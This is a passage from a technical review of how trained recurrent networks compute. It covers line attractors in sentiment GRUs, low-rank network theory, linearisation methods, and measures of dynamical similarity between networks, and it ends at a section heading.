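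In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for the missing mechanism. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the Yelp GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to a level close to that of the bag-of-words model. They then trained a network on a toy language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the values of the next four. Ordinary positive and negative words moved the state along the line, but "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line, to places where the following word had a different effect.

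An invented example with two variables shows how this can work. Let p be the position along the line and m the distance from it:

p(t+1) = p(t) + (1 − 2m(t)) v(t)

m(t+1) = 0.79 m(t) + n(t)

Here v is the value of the current word, and n is 1 for "not" and 0 for anything else. If "good" has a value of 1 and comes straight after "not", m is 1 and "good" contributes −1. With one neutral word in between, m has fallen to 0.79 and "good" contributes −0.58. With three, it contributes about zero. The contribution of "good" can change in this way because the update multiplies m by v, which a linear update can't do. In terms of Mante's rule, "not" changes i, the push that the next word gives.

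In the Yelp GRU, nobody knew in advance which words worked like this. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next input. "Not", "never" and "definitely" were among those with a large effect, but so were "two" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where these words pushed the state. Displacements along them faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. (The 0.79 in the example corresponds to 4.3.)

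They also tested whether the network's accuracy depends on this part of its state space. Removing the state's component in this part at every step reduced accuracy about as much as shuffling the words did. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in the first study because it comes from changing the network's state and observing the result.

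A word's position in the review also matters slightly. The GRU starts from a state that acts like the word "extremely", which strengthens the first words. Removing this effect made the GRU misclassify 68 more test reviews, or 0.17%. The last words also count for more, because part of each word's effect takes about 50 steps to fade.

Finally, they added these effects to the bag of words. The extended version has 400 modifier words, whose influence fades with distance, and extra weights for the words they modify and for the beginning and end of a review. Its accuracy on Yelp was 95.63%, compared with 93.57% for their plain bag of words and 95.84% for the GRU, so the additions closed about 90% of the gap between the plain bag of words and the GRU.

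This comes close to an explicit algorithm for the GRU. But the extended model's weights came from training on the reviews, not from the GRU, and two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. On IMDB the extended model scored higher than the GRU, 90.75% to 89.63%. The experiment that removed directions from the GRU's state is therefore better evidence about the GRU.

### More than two classes

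In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that a network sorting text into three classes, such as sports, business and science news, keeps only two numbers instead of a count for each class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so only the differences between scores matter, and two numbers are enough to record them. For example, counts of 5, 3 and 2 lead to the same answer as counts of 6, 4 and 3.

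The slow points of these networks formed a roughly equilateral triangle, with one class at each corner. A word like "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner. With four classes the triangle became a tetrahedron, and N classes gave a shape with N − 1 dimensions. The researchers confirmed this for up to ten classes in an artificial language with one evidence word per class and a neutral word. In this language, unlike in real text, they knew exactly what a network had to count.

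The shape formed by the slow points depended on the kind of label. For star ratings, they formed a plane instead of the line one might expect. One direction roughly tracked whether a word was good or bad, and the other how strong it was, so several mild complaints didn't have the same effect as one "horrible". When a text could have several labels at once, each label needed its own count. For two emotions, "admiration" and "approval", the state moved over a two-dimensional surface, which was a square in an artificial version of the task.

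Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from a table of how often each word occurs in each class, without looking inside a network. The prediction isn't guaranteed to hold, because a strong penalty on large weights during training (regularisation) can reduce the number of dimensions, and a weak one can increase it. They also point out that counting alone can't solve harder language tasks, such as translation.

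### Why linear steps go astray

All these accounts explain how the networks reach their answers. Following the exact trajectory is much harder, and a single unit shows why. The unit h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t)) from the first section has fixed points at 0 and ±0.859. Suppose we replace it with its linearisation at whichever fixed point is nearest and start it at h = 0.1.

| Step | True state | Chained linear steps | Fixed point used |
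|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.338 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.506 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.582 | 0.720 | 0.859 |
| 6 | 0.703 | 0.804 | 0.859 |

The error grows from less than 1% to 24% in five steps, because each step starts from the previous step's mistake. Here the error eventually disappears, and both runs end at 0.859. A network that stores a count has no such correction, because the property that lets it remember evidence also preserves the errors of its approximation. Suppose each linear step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction. If displacements halve at every step, the total error never exceeds 0.02. If they instead decay along a line with a time constant of 1,000 words, the total reaches about 1.6 after 175 words.

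Choosing the expansion point, the state at which to linearise, is a separate problem. When the true state is 0.444, the fixed point at 0.859 is slightly nearer than the one at 0. Linearising there predicts 0.695 for the next step, while linearising at 0 predicts 0.666. The correct value is 0.582, so the nearer point gives the worse prediction. With hundreds of slow points in a high-dimensional space, there is no simple rule for choosing the best one.

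Existing theory offers little help. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a network behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue there has a size of exactly 1. A perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue at every point, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Fitting a single linear map to the recorded hidden states is one way to avoid the choice. *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (2021) does this, after reducing their dimension, for a sentiment classifier and for a network that classifies heart recordings. But a single linear map can't have several isolated fixed points, so this approach doesn't suit a network like the three-bit memory.

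### A second network that picks the point

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, let a second network choose. At each step this "expansion network" E reads the current approximate state a and returns an expansion point e. The approximation then takes one linear step around that point:

e = E(a(t))

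a(t+1) = e + J(e) (a(t) − e) + K(e) x(t)

J(e) is the Jacobian of the original network at e, and K(e) is the corresponding matrix for its inputs. Both come directly from the original network's weights, so E is the only new part. (If the task has a constant cue, x is measured relative to it.)

The original network and E train together. The loss penalises the task errors of both the original network and the approximation, movement of the original network at the chosen points, and distance between the two trajectories. After training, the approximation can run by itself from start to finish.

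Smith and colleagues tried this with a 100-unit GRU on the three-bit memory task and with a network of 128 standard units on a version of Mante's task. Over trials of 25 steps, they measured the average distance between the true and approximate states as a fraction of the true state's length.

| Task | Standard linearisation, one step at a time | Switching approximation, whole run |
|---|---|---|
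| Three-bit memory | 29% | 3.6% |
| Choosing which evidence to integrate | 39% | 0.9% |

The comparison gives a large advantage to standard linearisation, which restarts from the true state at every step. Without these restarts, its runs would have diverged. The new method's error was still 8 times smaller on the first task and 42 times smaller on the second.

However, the two columns describe different networks. The standard method linearised networks that had been trained alone, while joint training also optimised the original network to be easy to approximate. On the memory task, this changed how the network worked. The ordinary GRU had stable points at the corners of a cube and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU had eight points at which some displacements barely faded, and similar points between the corners instead of saddles. The same change occurred when joint training started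 from the ordinary GRU's trained weights. On the evidence task, the two networks worked in much the same way.

Joint training is therefore a good way to build a network that one can follow, but using it to explain an existing network is risky. The explanation also contains another trained network, E, which for the evidence task has two layers of 128 units and about 33,000 weights, twice as many as the original network's recurrent connections. We can check each point that E outputs by running the original network for one step from that point. But without analysing E, we can't say why it outputs that point or what it would output for an unusual input. The low error measured on test trials doesn't bound the error on other trials.

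This hardly mattered for a 100-unit GRU that Smith and colleagues fitted to recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. E's outputs varied slightly, but the linearisation had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, so a single linear system was enough. The formula for linear networks gives a closed-form solution for the state of this approximation at any time, and the fitted GRU stayed close to that solution in the trials they show.

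### Testing against a known system

An approximation can have a small error along the trajectory and still have the wrong dynamics. This problem is worse for researchers who model brain recordings, because they can't look up the true equations. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) therefore use trained networks as stand-ins for brains. They generate artificial recordings from a network whose equations they know, fit a second model to the recordings and compare its dynamics with those of the original network.

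Such a model can reproduce the recordings almost perfectly and still have features that the original lacks, such as an extra resting state. According to earlier work that Versteeg and colleagues cite, models with such features often reproduce recordings better than models without them, so choosing the model with the lowest error can be misleading.

A model that also has to infer the inputs can go wrong in another way. Suppose the true system adds up its inputs, which are 1, 1 and −1, so its states are 1, 2 and 1. A model with no memory can produce the same states by inferring that the inputs were 1, 2 and 1 and copying them. Anyone who has the network's weights also has its inputs and can rule this out.

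The toolkit scores models separately on how well they reproduce activity, whether they add spurious features and whether they infer the right inputs. Other comparisons with known systems are less systematic. *JEDI* uses a network trained on a memory task as ground truth but compares the true and inferred fixed points only qualitatively. Smith and colleagues made a similar check on the memory task. They ran a separate search of the jointly trained GRU and found that its slowest points clustered around the points given by E.

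### Correcting the whole run at once

Recent work on recurrent language models linearises every step around a guess of the entire trajectory, rather than around fixed points. It then solves the resulting linear system and uses the solution as the next guess. This is Newton's method, the repeated correction mentioned earlier as a way to run nonlinear networks in parallel.

For the tanh unit above, we can keep the starting state of 0.1 and guess that every later state is zero. The first round of linearisation puts the sixth state at 1.131, which is far too high. The second gives 0.725 and the third 0.703, which is correct to three decimals. Errors no longer build up, because each round linearises around a better trajectory than the last.

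*ParaRNN* (2025) applies this to versions of the GRU and LSTM in language models with 400 million parameters. The method consistently converged in about three rounds, both before and after training. For a text of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), merging the linear steps in pairs takes 10 stages per round. Three rounds therefore take about 30 stages, compared with 1,024 ordinary steps.

This speed requires the Jacobians. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) compares several methods on GRUs with random weights, including a simpler one that replaces every Jacobian with the identity matrix. That method needed nearly as many rounds as there were steps.

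Newton's method therefore computes the trajectory but doesn't make the network easier to understand. It produces the same list of states as running the network, with no shorter description of how they arise, and it needs a new calculation for every text. Its fast convergence suggests that these language models are far from chaotic. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) reports that such methods can perform poorly near the "edge of stability", the boundary between networks in which small disturbances fade and networks in which they grow. A line attractor is on that boundary, since disturbances along it neither fade nor grow. Being on the boundary need not slow the method down, because a purely linear integrator takes only one round, but a network that combines long memory with strong nonlinearity may need many more than three.

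## Low-rank and linear networks with equations in a few variables

Marraffa and colleagues had to fit their one-variable equation to simulated runs because an ordinary weight matrix gives no obvious way to shorten the network's equations. A researcher who restricts the weights in advance can derive a short equation instead. In a low-rank network, the connection matrix is built from a few pairs of vectors, and each pair adds one variable to the short equation.

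### One pair of vectors gives one variable

Take N tanh units in continuous time, with time measured in multiples of a unit's own time constant:

hᵢ′ = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(hⱼ)

In a rank-one network, two lists of N numbers, m and n, determine every weight: Jᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N. With 1,000 units, 2,000 numbers determine a million weights. Substitute this for Jᵢⱼ, and mᵢ comes out of the sum:

hᵢ′ = −hᵢ + mᵢ × (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(hⱼ)

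The sum is now the same for every unit, so at each moment the recurrent connections deliver a single number, which each unit scales by its own mᵢ. Any part of the hidden state that is not proportional to m gets no support and decays as e^(−t). After 5 units of time, less than 1% of it is left. What remains has the form hᵢ = κmᵢ, where κ is one number for the whole network. Putting this into the equation and dividing by mᵢ gives

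κ′ = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(mⱼκ).

This is exact in a network of any size if the state starts along m. For example, if every mⱼ is 1 and every nⱼ is 1.5, the resting states solve κ = 1.5 tanh κ. This is the one-unit equation from the first section with κ = 1.5h, so the solutions are 0 and ±1.29.

### Averaging over many units

The equation still contains a sum over all N units. If N is large and the pairs (mⱼ, nⱼ) are independent random draws, the sum is close to an average that depends only on their distribution. Let the distribution be Gaussian, with both means zero, a variance of 1 for m and a covariance of σ between m and n. Each nⱼ is then σmⱼ plus a remainder that is independent of mⱼ and averages to zero. The remainder contributes nothing to the average, which therefore equals σ times the average of m tanh(mκ).

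For a standard normal m, integration by parts shows that the average of m g(m) equals the average of g′(m), for any smooth g that doesn't grow too fast. With g(m) = tanh(mκ), the derivative is κ times the slope of tanh at mκ. Write G(κ) for the average slope over all units. Then

κ′ = −κ + σ G(κ) κ.

At κ = 0, every unit is on the steep part of its tanh and G is 1. As κ grows, more units reach the flat parts and G falls towards zero. The network is at rest if κ = 0 or if σG(κ) = 1. When σ is 1 or less, the second condition has no nonzero solution, and all activity dies away. When σ is above 1, zero is unstable and there are two more resting states, one positive and one negative, both stable.

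With σ = 2, the average slope has to fall to one half, which happens at κ = ±1.34. At κ = 1 the slope is 0.61, so κ grows at a rate of 0.21. At κ = 2 the slope is 0.36, so κ shrinks at a rate of 0.54.

Near zero the equation is κ′ ≈ (σ − 1)κ, so in a network with σ = 0.99, κ decays with a time constant of 100, although each unit has a time constant of 1. Such a long time constant requires the same fine tuning as in the linear integrator, but here the tuning applies to a statistic of the weights.

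The averaged equation is exact only for infinitely many units. In a network of 1,000 units where σ = 2 and n has variance 5, the actual average of mⱼnⱼ typically differs from 2 by about 0.1. Anyone who has the weights can avoid this error by using the exact sum, but then loses the simple condition on σ.

### Tasks built from chosen vectors

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, used equations like these to design networks. An input of strength b along a vector I adds bI to the hidden state, and the averaged equation becomes

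κ′ = −κ + (σκ + βb) G,

where β is the covariance between n and I, and G now also depends on b. The vector n therefore determines which inputs count, and m determines where their effect appears. In the terms of Mante's analysis, m is the direction of the line and n, up to scale, is the selection vector for small activity near zero.

In the first task, the network must respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B. The stimuli are random vectors, I_A and I_B, and a third random vector, w, holds the readout weights. With m = w and n = I_A, stimulus A produces a nonzero κ, which the readout detects. Stimulus B drives the individual units just as strongly, but it has almost no overlap with n, so κ stays near zero.

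In the second task, the network must respond only if a noisy input is strong enough on average. This requires a threshold, so they gave m and n enough overlap to create two stable states. A strong enough input removes the lower state, and κ jumps to the upper one. The third task reverses the correct responses to A and B depending on a cue. It needs two pairs of vectors, one for each rule, and the cue raises the threshold of the pair that should stay inactive. The fourth task is a version of Mante's task and also uses a rank-two network.

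They also added random weights with standard deviation g/√N to every connection. On their own, these weights produce chaotic activity if g is above 1. With them included, the theory needs another equation for the variance they create, and κ describes only the average over many random draws. Random weights reduce κ, and if they are much stronger than the structured part, κ falls to zero and only chaotic activity remains. In the first task, the readout averages over all the units, so its error falls as 1/√N.

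These networks are proof that rank two is enough for quite flexible behaviour. But the researchers chose the vectors, so we can't infer from these networks what training would produce.

### Why a cue may need several populations

The averaged equation also implies that a cue cannot change the relative strength of two kinds of evidence in a rank-one network. Suppose the two kinds have covariances β₁ and β₂. All the inputs, including the cue, enter as a sum multiplied by G. The cue can lower G, but that weakens both kinds of evidence equally and leaves their ratio at β₁ to β₂.

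Two populations of units with different statistics remove this limitation. Suppose half the units have covariances of 2 and 0 with the two kinds of evidence, and the other half have covariances of 0 and 2. Averaged over the whole network, each kind of evidence has a weight of 1. If a cue then drives the second half so strongly that its average slope drops to 0.1, the weight of the second kind of evidence falls to 0.1, while the weight of the first stays at 1. A second cue that drives the first half instead has the opposite effect.

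Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, found this mechanism in low-rank networks they had trained. For several tasks, the networks needed only more dimensions, and the units' connections could be drawn from a single distribution. They needed several populations for tasks in which the same input must lead to different outputs, and they switched between rules by changing the populations' slopes. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's design needs only one population because it has two variables, each with a threshold that the cue can move.

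### What a few variables can do

Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) worked out the general case in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*. A network with R pairs of vectors has R variables, and the number σ becomes an R × R matrix of covariances. For a single population with zero means and no input, they proved that if this matrix has distinct real eigenvalues, the network has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank.

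Each eigenvalue λ above 1 creates a pair of fixed points, at which the average slope has fallen to 1/λ, but only the pair with the largest eigenvalue is stable. Suppose the eigenvalues are 2 and 1.5. At the fixed points for 1.5, a displacement along the direction for 2 grows at a rate of 2/1.5 − 1 = 0.33, so these points are saddles. Storing three bits takes eight stable states, so a single population of this kind can't do it, even if its rank is 100.

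If the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair, the network oscillates instead. With eigenvalues 1.6 ± 0.8i, linearisation at the centre predicts a rotation of 0.8 radians per unit of time. On the actual cycle the average slope is 1/1.6, so the state rotates at 0.5 radians per unit of time. The prediction from the centre is therefore 60% too high here, although it worked well for Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network.

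If the two largest eigenvalues are equal, the averaged theory predicts a ring of resting states. In simulations of 1,000 units, random differences between the vectors make these eigenvalues unequal. The state still moves quickly to the ring, but then drifts slowly along it to a stable point, usually one of two. Marraffa and colleagues found a similar imperfect ring in a trained network.

More populations allow more stable states. In one of Beiran's rank-one examples, the covariances in two equal populations are −10 and 4.5, and the first population has much larger entries in m, so its units reach the flat parts of their tanhs at much smaller κ. The effective feedback, which takes the place of σG, is −2.75 at κ = 0, about 1.09 at κ = 4 and about 0.80 at κ = 10. A resting state other than zero requires a feedback of exactly 1. The feedback rises through 1 between κ = 0 and 4, giving an unstable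 resting state, and falls through 1 between κ = 4 and 10, giving a stable one. This stable state, its mirror image at negative κ and zero are three stable states on a single line.

The Hopfield network is a special case in which R stored patterns give rank R and 2ᴿ populations, one for each combination of signs. With three pairs of vectors and eight populations, Beiran and colleagues obtained six stable states, and stronger connections added eight more at the corners of a cube. Hopfield theorists regard these eight as spurious mixtures of the stored patterns, but a three-bit memory needs stable states at all eight corners.

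With enough populations and a constant input, a rank-R network can approximate any reasonably well-behaved system of R variables within a bounded region. The theorem doesn't give the number of populations needed. Beiran and colleagues tested the approximation on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable model of an uneven oscillation. They chose the statistics of m at random and found those of n by linear regression on a grid of 900 states. Fifteen populations gave a similar cycle with a somewhat different shape and frequency, and the error kept falling as they added more.

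Low rank limits the number of variables in the description, but the equation for those variables can still be complicated. With enough populations, a rank-two network can produce almost any dynamics possible in two variables, and a rank-three network can be chaotic.

### Finding every fixed point at low rank

For ReLU units, low rank also makes it possible to list all the fixed points. In a rank-one network, every fixed point lies on the line h = κm, because any part of the state outside it decays to zero. Each unit switches on or off at a single value of κ, so the N units divide the line into at most N + 1 linear regions, compared with 2ᴺ in the full state space. Checking each region for fixed points requires solving one linear equation in κ.

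Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues extended this to any rank in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*. With rank R, the marks become flat cuts through R dimensions, and the formula for counting regions given earlier applies with R in place of the number of state variables. For a fixed R, the number of linear systems to solve grows at most in proportion to Nᴿ, and each has only R equations. For 100 units this gives:

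| Rank | Systems to solve, at most | Equations in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 2 |
| 5 | about 79 million | 5 |
| No restriction | about 10³⁰ | 100 |

If one of the small systems has no unique solution, the region may contain a line of fixed points instead of an isolated one. When the rank is too high for a complete search to be practical, Pals and colleagues suggest that SCYFI could search only the regions that the network can reach.

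Their reduction to R variables also requires any noise to lie in the space spanned by the m vectors. This is a strong assumption for a brain, where each neuron has its own noise. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, found that high-dimensional noise can make the activity high-dimensional even if the connections have low rank.

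### Replacing a full-rank network

Networks trained without restrictions usually have full-rank weight matrices. The obvious way to simplify such a matrix is to use singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of rank-one modes ordered by strength, and keep only the strongest few. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, instead proposed LINT, a method that records the activity of every unit in the original network and trains the vectors of a low-rank network to reproduce that activity.

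They applied both methods to networks trained on a version of Mante's task. A fitted rank-one network reproduced the activity well, while truncation needed rank four or five for similar accuracy, and a much higher rank for networks trained with other settings. Rank two was enough for judging whether two successive stimuli match. For recalling the K-th last of a series of +1s and −1s, the required rank grew in proportion to K.

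Besides comparing activity, Valente and colleagues tested the fitted network in two other ways. They connected the original readout to it, and it made the right choices although nobody had trained it to do so. The most demanding test used the fitted network for Mante's task. They identified two populations in it with strong weights from the cues, and predicted how silencing either one would affect each context. Silencing the same units in the original network confirmed the mechanism, even though the original's own input weights did not reveal these populations.

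The fitted weights need not match the true ones. To check this, Valente and colleagues generated data from low-rank networks of 512 units and fitted new low-rank networks to that data. The fits explained 91% to 98% of the variation in activity, but the correlation between true and fitted weights was only 0.39 to 0.57. In their theory, n affects activity only through its overlaps with m and the inputs. After they removed the parts of n that have no such overlap, the correlation rose to between 0.93 and 0.99 on three tasks and to 0.63 on the matching task.

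The equation for κ is exact for the fitted network, but experiments are needed to test whether it describes the original, as with Marraffa's fitted polynomials. Two networks that match well on the recorded trials could still respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

### What the weaker connections do

Unfamiliar inputs mattered in a study of navigation by Hawes and Nolan (2026), *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. They used reinforcement learning to train a network of 512 ReLU units to find a reward on a track. The track was 200 units long, with the reward zone at positions 95 to 105. At each step the network chose to stop or go, and its speed while moving varied at random. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to estimate its position by adding up its speeds.

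The first two principal components of the network's activity, the directions in which it varied most, were enough to decode the position accurately. When the researchers held these two components at their values for a place near the reward, the network stopped wherever it was on the track. The connection matrix had full rank, but its two strongest modes were on average about five times as strong as the rest. The network thus resembles a low-rank network with some leftover noise in the weights.

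Hawes and Nolan then kept only the strongest modes. With five, the network still earned more than 75% of the rewards at the speeds it had trained on, but it stopped too often after the reward zone. It needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99%. When they halved the speeds, a network with 128 modes earned no rewards on trials without a cue.

To find out why, the researchers changed the speed for a single step. In the full network, the position represented by the two leading modes was wrong at first but was corrected on the next step. When they cut the network to two modes just before the speed change, the error remained. The correction came from many weak contributions by later modes, and when these were blocked, the network earned no rewards without a cue. A network trained on a two-dimensional maze made similar errors when cut to rank two. With 64 modes, it earned as many rewards as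 the full network but took less efficient routes.

The single-step experiment is good evidence that this network relies on its weaker modes. The ranks of 128 and 224 are less informative because they come from truncation, which gave rank 4 or 5 where a fitted network needed only rank 1. A fitted network might do the navigation task with far fewer dimensions. Integration needs only one variable, since a running total of the speeds gives the right position at any speed. High rank is therefore probably a feature of the trained solution, not a requirement of the task. Hawes and Nolan write that it is unclear why reinforcement learning produces such solutions.

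Anyone who simplifies a trained network should test the simplified version outside the training conditions. At the usual speeds, the five-mode network looks like a slightly noisy copy of the original, and the absence of the mechanism becomes clear only when the speeds change.

### Linear networks, where training can be solved too

The analyses so far hold the weights fixed. In linear networks, one can also derive how the weights change during training, as Bordelon and colleagues did for integration. Proca and colleagues (2025) analysed linear networks that learn leaky integration. *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) adds noise inside the network.

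Their network receives a single input x(t) through weights u, and its output is the sum of the hidden state's entries weighted by v:

h′ = −γh + Wh + x(t)u

Here γ is the rate at which a unit's activity decays on its own. As in the one-unit integrator, the average output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and an input of age t has weight f(t) = e^(−γt) vᵀe^(Wt)u. The matrix e^(Wt) is the continuous-time counterpart of multiplying by W repeatedly. The target is a leaky integrator with weights e^(−ct), where c is a chosen rate. If the input is white noise, whose values at different times are unrelated, the average squared error depends only on the difference between f(t) and e^(−ct). The training loss can then be computed exactly, without sampling inputs.

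Small initial weights simplify training further. Without noise, u at first grows in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u. Their sum therefore grows exponentially while their difference shrinks, so the two vectors align. The change in W is proportional to vuᵀ, so W comes close to having rank one, without anyone imposing it. After this alignment phase, three numbers are enough to describe training: the sizes of u and v, and the rate k at which the network forgets along their common direction. For 100 units, they replace 10,200 weights. With u and v now standing for sizes, the loss is

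(uv)²/(4k) − uv/(k + c) + 1/(4c).

Suppose that γ = 1 and c = 0.1, so the target's memory lasts ten times as long as a single unit's. An untrained network outputs almost nothing and has a loss of 2.5. While k stays at 1, adjusting u and v can lower the loss only to 1.67. The loss can reach zero only if k falls to 0.1, which requires one eigenvalue of W to grow from 0 to 0.9. Bordelon and colleagues track this eigenvalue.

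Noise changes which solution training finds. Without noise, many networks have the same loss, because one can mix the units in any reversible way and adjust the weights to compensate. Vastola and Rajan show that noise makes training favour the less noisy directions. In the same example, u and v grow at a rate of 0.69 along a direction with noise level 1 and at 0.54 along one with noise level 2. After 10 units of training time, they are nearly five times as large along the less noisy direction. Noise also favours large input weights and small readout weights, since small readout weights pass on less noise.

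A penalty on large weights limits this, but then strong noise can stop learning. With a penalty strength of 0.2 in this example, noise levels above about 7.9 make small weights shrink to zero, and the network ends up outputting nothing.

These results assume linear units, white-noise input, a single target filter and gradient descent in tiny steps. The solution for three variables also requires small initial weights. A tanh network is approximately linear at the start of training if its activity is small: tanh(0.1) is only 0.3% below 0.1, but tanh(1) is 24% below 1. A ReLU bends at zero, so it isn't approximately linear even for tiny signals unless a constant input keeps it on.

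Once the nonlinearity matters, the derivation fails at its first step, because past inputs no longer have fixed weights. No single function f(t) then describes the network, so the loss no longer reduces to a comparison of two functions. Units also can't be mixed freely, because tanh acts on each unit separately and mixing before it gives a different result from mixing after it. A linear network also can't have two separate stable states, so the theory can't describe how a network learns to commit to a decision.

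Theories of learning in nonlinear networks usually describe averages over many units instead of individual weights. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), for example, studies networks whose weights change slowly in response to feedback. It derives equations for the statistics of their activity as learning turns chaos into reliable behaviour.

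## Networks that perform alike but compute differently

Researchers have trained many networks on the same task and compared them to find out how often networks with the same score work differently inside. On simple tasks, ordinary training repeatedly produces much the same mechanism. But researchers who search for other mechanisms find many, some of which can be reached by changing the weights only slightly.

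### Thousands of networks on three tasks

The experiments in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* cover the standard network, the update-gate network, the GRU and the LSTM. For each architecture, the researchers used either tanh or ReLU units, three sizes from 64 to 256 units, and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, for a total of 96 configurations. They trained each configuration from 30 random starts, giving 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the three-bit memory, generating a sine wave of a requested frequency, and a version of Mante's task.

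They first compared the geometry of the activity with a method called SVCCA. It keeps the directions that account for about 95% of the variance in each network's activity, finds the linear transformations that make two networks' activity correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function (tanh or ReLU).

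The fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit task, the researchers started 100 runs just beside each fixed point and recorded where they ended. The resulting graphs of transition probabilities between fixed points were very similar across architectures. On the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point inside each loop, with a rotation frequency close to the target. On Mante's task, all the networks had an approximate line attractor, but standard networks integrated evidence along a single direction, while gated networks spread it over many.

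The case for universality is a little weaker than it sounds. The graph comparison only works for networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number. They discarded less than 10% of the networks, but these may have been the ones that differed most from the rest. On Mante's task, the arrangement of fixed points still depended on whether the units were tanh or ReLU.

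Geometry can be a poor guide to function. Trained ReLU networks were geometrically more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks, even though the untrained networks can't do the task.

Other tasks allow more varied solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks trained with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions. These solutions fell into a handful of types, and the researchers could partly predict a network's type from its activity on ordinary trials. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* also reports several internal structures for one task and loss, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across independent training runs.

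### Measuring dynamical similarity

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares networks without needing their fixed points. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), a study of models that perform cognitive tasks, uses a typical version. It reduces each network's recorded states to their main components and joins each state to several earlier ones. It then fits a matrix A that predicts the next joined state from the current one. The longer description helps because a nonlinear system can follow a nearly linear rule if we track enough quantities. The distance between two networks is

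d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖,

where C can be any rotation or reflection and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If one matrix has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and the other has 0.5 and 0.9, with zeros elsewhere, the distance is zero, because swapping the axes is a reflection.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that neither a small nor a large distance settles whether two systems have the same dynamics. They treat two systems f and g as having the same dynamics if they are conjugate, meaning that some reversible relabelling h matches their states so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). Running f for one step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling first and then running g for one step.

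DSA can miss a conjugacy, as it does for the two matrices from the example of Mante's task, [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]] under the motion cue and [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]] under the colour cue. Relabelling each state (a, b) of the colour system as (a + b, −b) turns it into the motion system, so the two are conjugate. But this relabelling skews the axes, which no rotation or reflection can do, and the smallest distance DSA can reach is 0.38.

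DSA can also make the opposite mistake and match systems that differ. In one system, the state is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that shifts one place to the left at each step. A second system does the same with 0s, 1s and 2s. The first has 2ⁿ states that return to themselves after n steps and the second has 3ⁿ, so no relabelling of states can match them. Yet the infinite matrices that describe the two systems are the same up to a generalised rotation, so DSA would put them at distance zero even with unlimited data.

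Godara and colleagues propose an alternative to DSA that only allows alignments that come from a relabelling of states. In one test, they described the same ten systems using two different sets of measurements. Their method reproduced the original pattern of distances with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.67 for DSA. However, they gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one, and for a trained network, nobody knows which family to search.

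Conjugacy can also treat systems as equivalent when they compute differently. The motion and colour systems are conjugate but select different evidence, because the inputs enter both in the same directions and conjugacy ignores inputs. It can ignore speed as well. The integrators h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) and h(t+1) = 0.99 h(t) are conjugate, since raising the size of the state to the power 0.0145 turns the first into the second. After ten steps the first keeps 0.1% of its starting value and the second keeps 90%, so only the second is useful as a memory. DSA is more helpful here because it separates the two, giving a distance of 0.49 between their multipliers.

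Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which moments produce similar hidden states in each network. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, point out that a network can keep the standard mechanism in a few directions and fill the others with large, irrelevant activity. Its CKA similarity to a standard network can then be arbitrarily close to zero, even though both do the task in the same way.

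### What makes trained networks more alike

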